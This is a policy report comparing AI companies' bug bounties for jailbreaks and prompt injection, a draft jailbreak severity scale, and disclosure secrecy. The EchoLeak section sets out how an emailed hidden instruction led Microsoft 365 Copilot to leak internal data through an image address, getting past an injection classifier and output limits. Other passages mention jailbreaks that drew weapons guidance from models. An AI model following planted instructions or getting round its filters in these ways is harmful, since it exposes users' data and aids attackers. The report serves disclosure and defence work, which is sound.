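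OpenAI runs separate public bounties for security and safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026. Prompt injection belongs to the safety bounty. A stranger's web page that makes an agent leak its user's mail is therefore a safety problem, while a bug that lets one customer open another's files is a security problem, even though the victim may lose the same documents. OpenAI reduces the confusion by letting both teams sort the reports and pass them to each other.

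OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular dangers. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts could win $10,000.

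OpenAI has since raised its rewards for other flaws. In November 2026 it increased its maximum payment for an exceptional critical finding to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, adds that the company plans a security sprint with outside researchers. The new maximum is nearly seven times the prize for the GPT-5 jailbreak. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the larger sum is a ceiling for the worst flaws, but the difference could still influence which flaws skilled researchers choose to look for.

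Anthropic has three channels for reports. Its public security bounty covers code and infrastructure. The policy it adopted in May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for them, and it doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The policy treats ways around Claude Code's permission prompt as vulnerabilities, and says that one broad fix under way may cover many of them. But if a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs those files, Anthropic considers the user responsible.

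The second channel is open only to people Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers their findings even after Anthropic has fixed the flaws.

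The third channel opened after the dispute over Fable 5 and takes reports of hacking jailbreaks from anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it requires no NDA. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. They receive no payment.

| Programme | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections | What a report must show | Secrecy and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
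| Google's AI programme | Excluded | Accepted only for the harm they cause | Damage to a victim's account or data, or another listed harm | Up to $20,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Excluded, with possible exceptions | Accepted | A harmful action or data leak, in at least 50% of tries | Paid |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 biological bounty (2025) | Universal ones | Not covered | Answers to all ten set questions | NDA; up to $25,000 |
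| Anthropic's security bounty | Excluded | Not mentioned | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | Publication once Anthropic agrees; paid |
| Anthropic's biological programme | Universal ones | Not covered | Detailed answers across a set of questions | NDA, even after a fix; up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Accepted for Fable 5 | Not covered | A possible hacking jailbreak | No NDA; agreed timing; unpaid |

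Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks and focus on conventional flaws such as data theft and access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Someone may have acted on his report, but a researcher in his position has no way to find out.

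### EchoLeak

Microsoft has treated at least one injection like any other serious flaw. In 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. The attacker only had to email an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow instructions hidden in it and put internal data into the address of an image. Loading the image sent the data out, without the employee having to click on anything.

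Microsoft gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, and a CVSS score of 9.3. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and the identifier served mainly as a public record.

Microsoft's notice didn't explain the repair in detail, but Aim Labs' description of the attack shows where engineers could intervene. The email first got past a classifier meant to detect injections. The stolen data then got past two limits in ordinary software, one that removed outside links from Copilot's answers and another that restricted where images could load from. Engineers could have stopped the data from leaving this way by fixing either limit, but that would not have made Copilot better at telling a stranger's instructions from its user's.

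EchoLeak suited the usual procedure partly because the attack had to send data out of the product, and that route could be blocked. The self-copying instructions that Håkon Måløy hid in Word documents were probably harder to deal with because they spread through drafts that people had asked Copilot to write, so there was no suspicious outside address to block.

Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems also rates a manipulated answer by what the product then does with it, much as Google pays for reports of the harm an injection causes. A company can apply this rule without deciding whether the model itself is defective.

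### Scoring a jailbreak

A jailbreak often has no victim's account to inspect, so its severity has to be measured differently. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for this, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which covers only hacking. The draft Anthropic published in July has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

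The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. Output that only an expert could sort into good and bad scores lower.
- **Breadth** measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
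- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks. It gets the highest score for discoverability because anyone can copy it, and it counts as broad because it works on so many tasks. Anthropic rates it CJS-4, at the top of the scale. A harmless SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

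Anthropic also uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's score can fall over time. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have produced a large capability gain. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today produces no gain and scores CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

Unlike the CJS scale, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) defines a flaw's base metrics as characteristics that stay constant over time, and puts changing threats in a separate group. Publicity about Log4Shell does not make an unpatched server any safer. The CJS scale measures what a criminal gains by using the model, and that gain shrinks when he can get the same help elsewhere. Google's early rules (2023) used a cruder version of this idea by excluding harm already possible with other tools.

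Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would score very low. If several weaker models could produce the same results, the bypass added little or no capability. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking abilities would have scored it much higher. The scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have shown that both sides needed to measure the capability gain.

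A technique scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score once it's public. That makes sense for deciding how urgently a company should act. It would be a bad basis for payment, because a researcher who kept a technique confidential could earn less than one whose technique leaked.

The draft also conflicts with most bounty rules on jailbreaks that are hard to fix. It says assessors may raise the severity level of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix, whereas Google and OpenAI have given the lack of a quick, discrete fix as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes.

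### Secrecy and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object to companies controlling what happens after a report. The biological programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic use marking schemes that participants can't see, and each company marks reports about its own model. A company that advertises how well its safeguards resisted testers has a reason to mark strictly. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite legal scholars on this incentive but have no direct evidence that it explains why any particular report went unacknowledged.

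The NDAs last indefinitely, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant is allowed to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Governments might not learn of the weakness either. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

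Some secrecy is justified. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the company can block it could help someone cause serious harm. A report on a biological jailbreak may contain dangerous instructions. Anthropic's terms also keep its test questions and classifier details confidential, and releasing those would help attackers prepare. These reasons don't explain why a participant can't say, a year later, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took six weeks to block it.

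Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber programme to outside pressure after the Fable episode, not to any difference in risk. Given the timing, pressure probably mattered, but the risks also differ. If a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can patch it, but nobody can patch a recipe for a pathogen. That difference would justify tighter rules on disclosing biological prompts and answers, but it would hardly justify permanent silence about everything else.

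The claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak safely goes slightly too far, because Anthropic's security policy gives an email address. The policy doesn't clearly protect the researcher, though. Anthropic promises not to sue people who research vulnerabilities under the policy's terms, but those terms exclude jailbreaks, and a researcher who tests for weapons advice may be breaking the company's usage rules.

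Their immediate proposals are modest. Companies would limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also publish their marking schemes, accept reports all year and share data on jailbreaks with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share such data.

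In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearing house would verify the researcher's identity, grade the report against a common standard with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay them from a fund the companies pay into, and disclose how long each company took to fix its models.

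A clearing house would deal with the conflict of interest in grading, and with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. It would also create a single store of working jailbreaks, which would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign governments. CERT/CC has handled dangerous software flaws for decades, but most of those flaws lose their value to attackers once people install a patch. A jailbreak with no lasting repair would stay valuable after the embargo, and the clearing house would have to decide how much anyone could say about it.

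Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may sell one on the black market. By that reasoning, its cyber programme has a serious weakness, because it asks people to report jailbreaks for free when a criminal would pay for them.

Part of the clearing house may already exist. In July 2026 a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC. Researchers can use this established coordinator without first finding the right person at each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage, and it can't make companies respond to reports.
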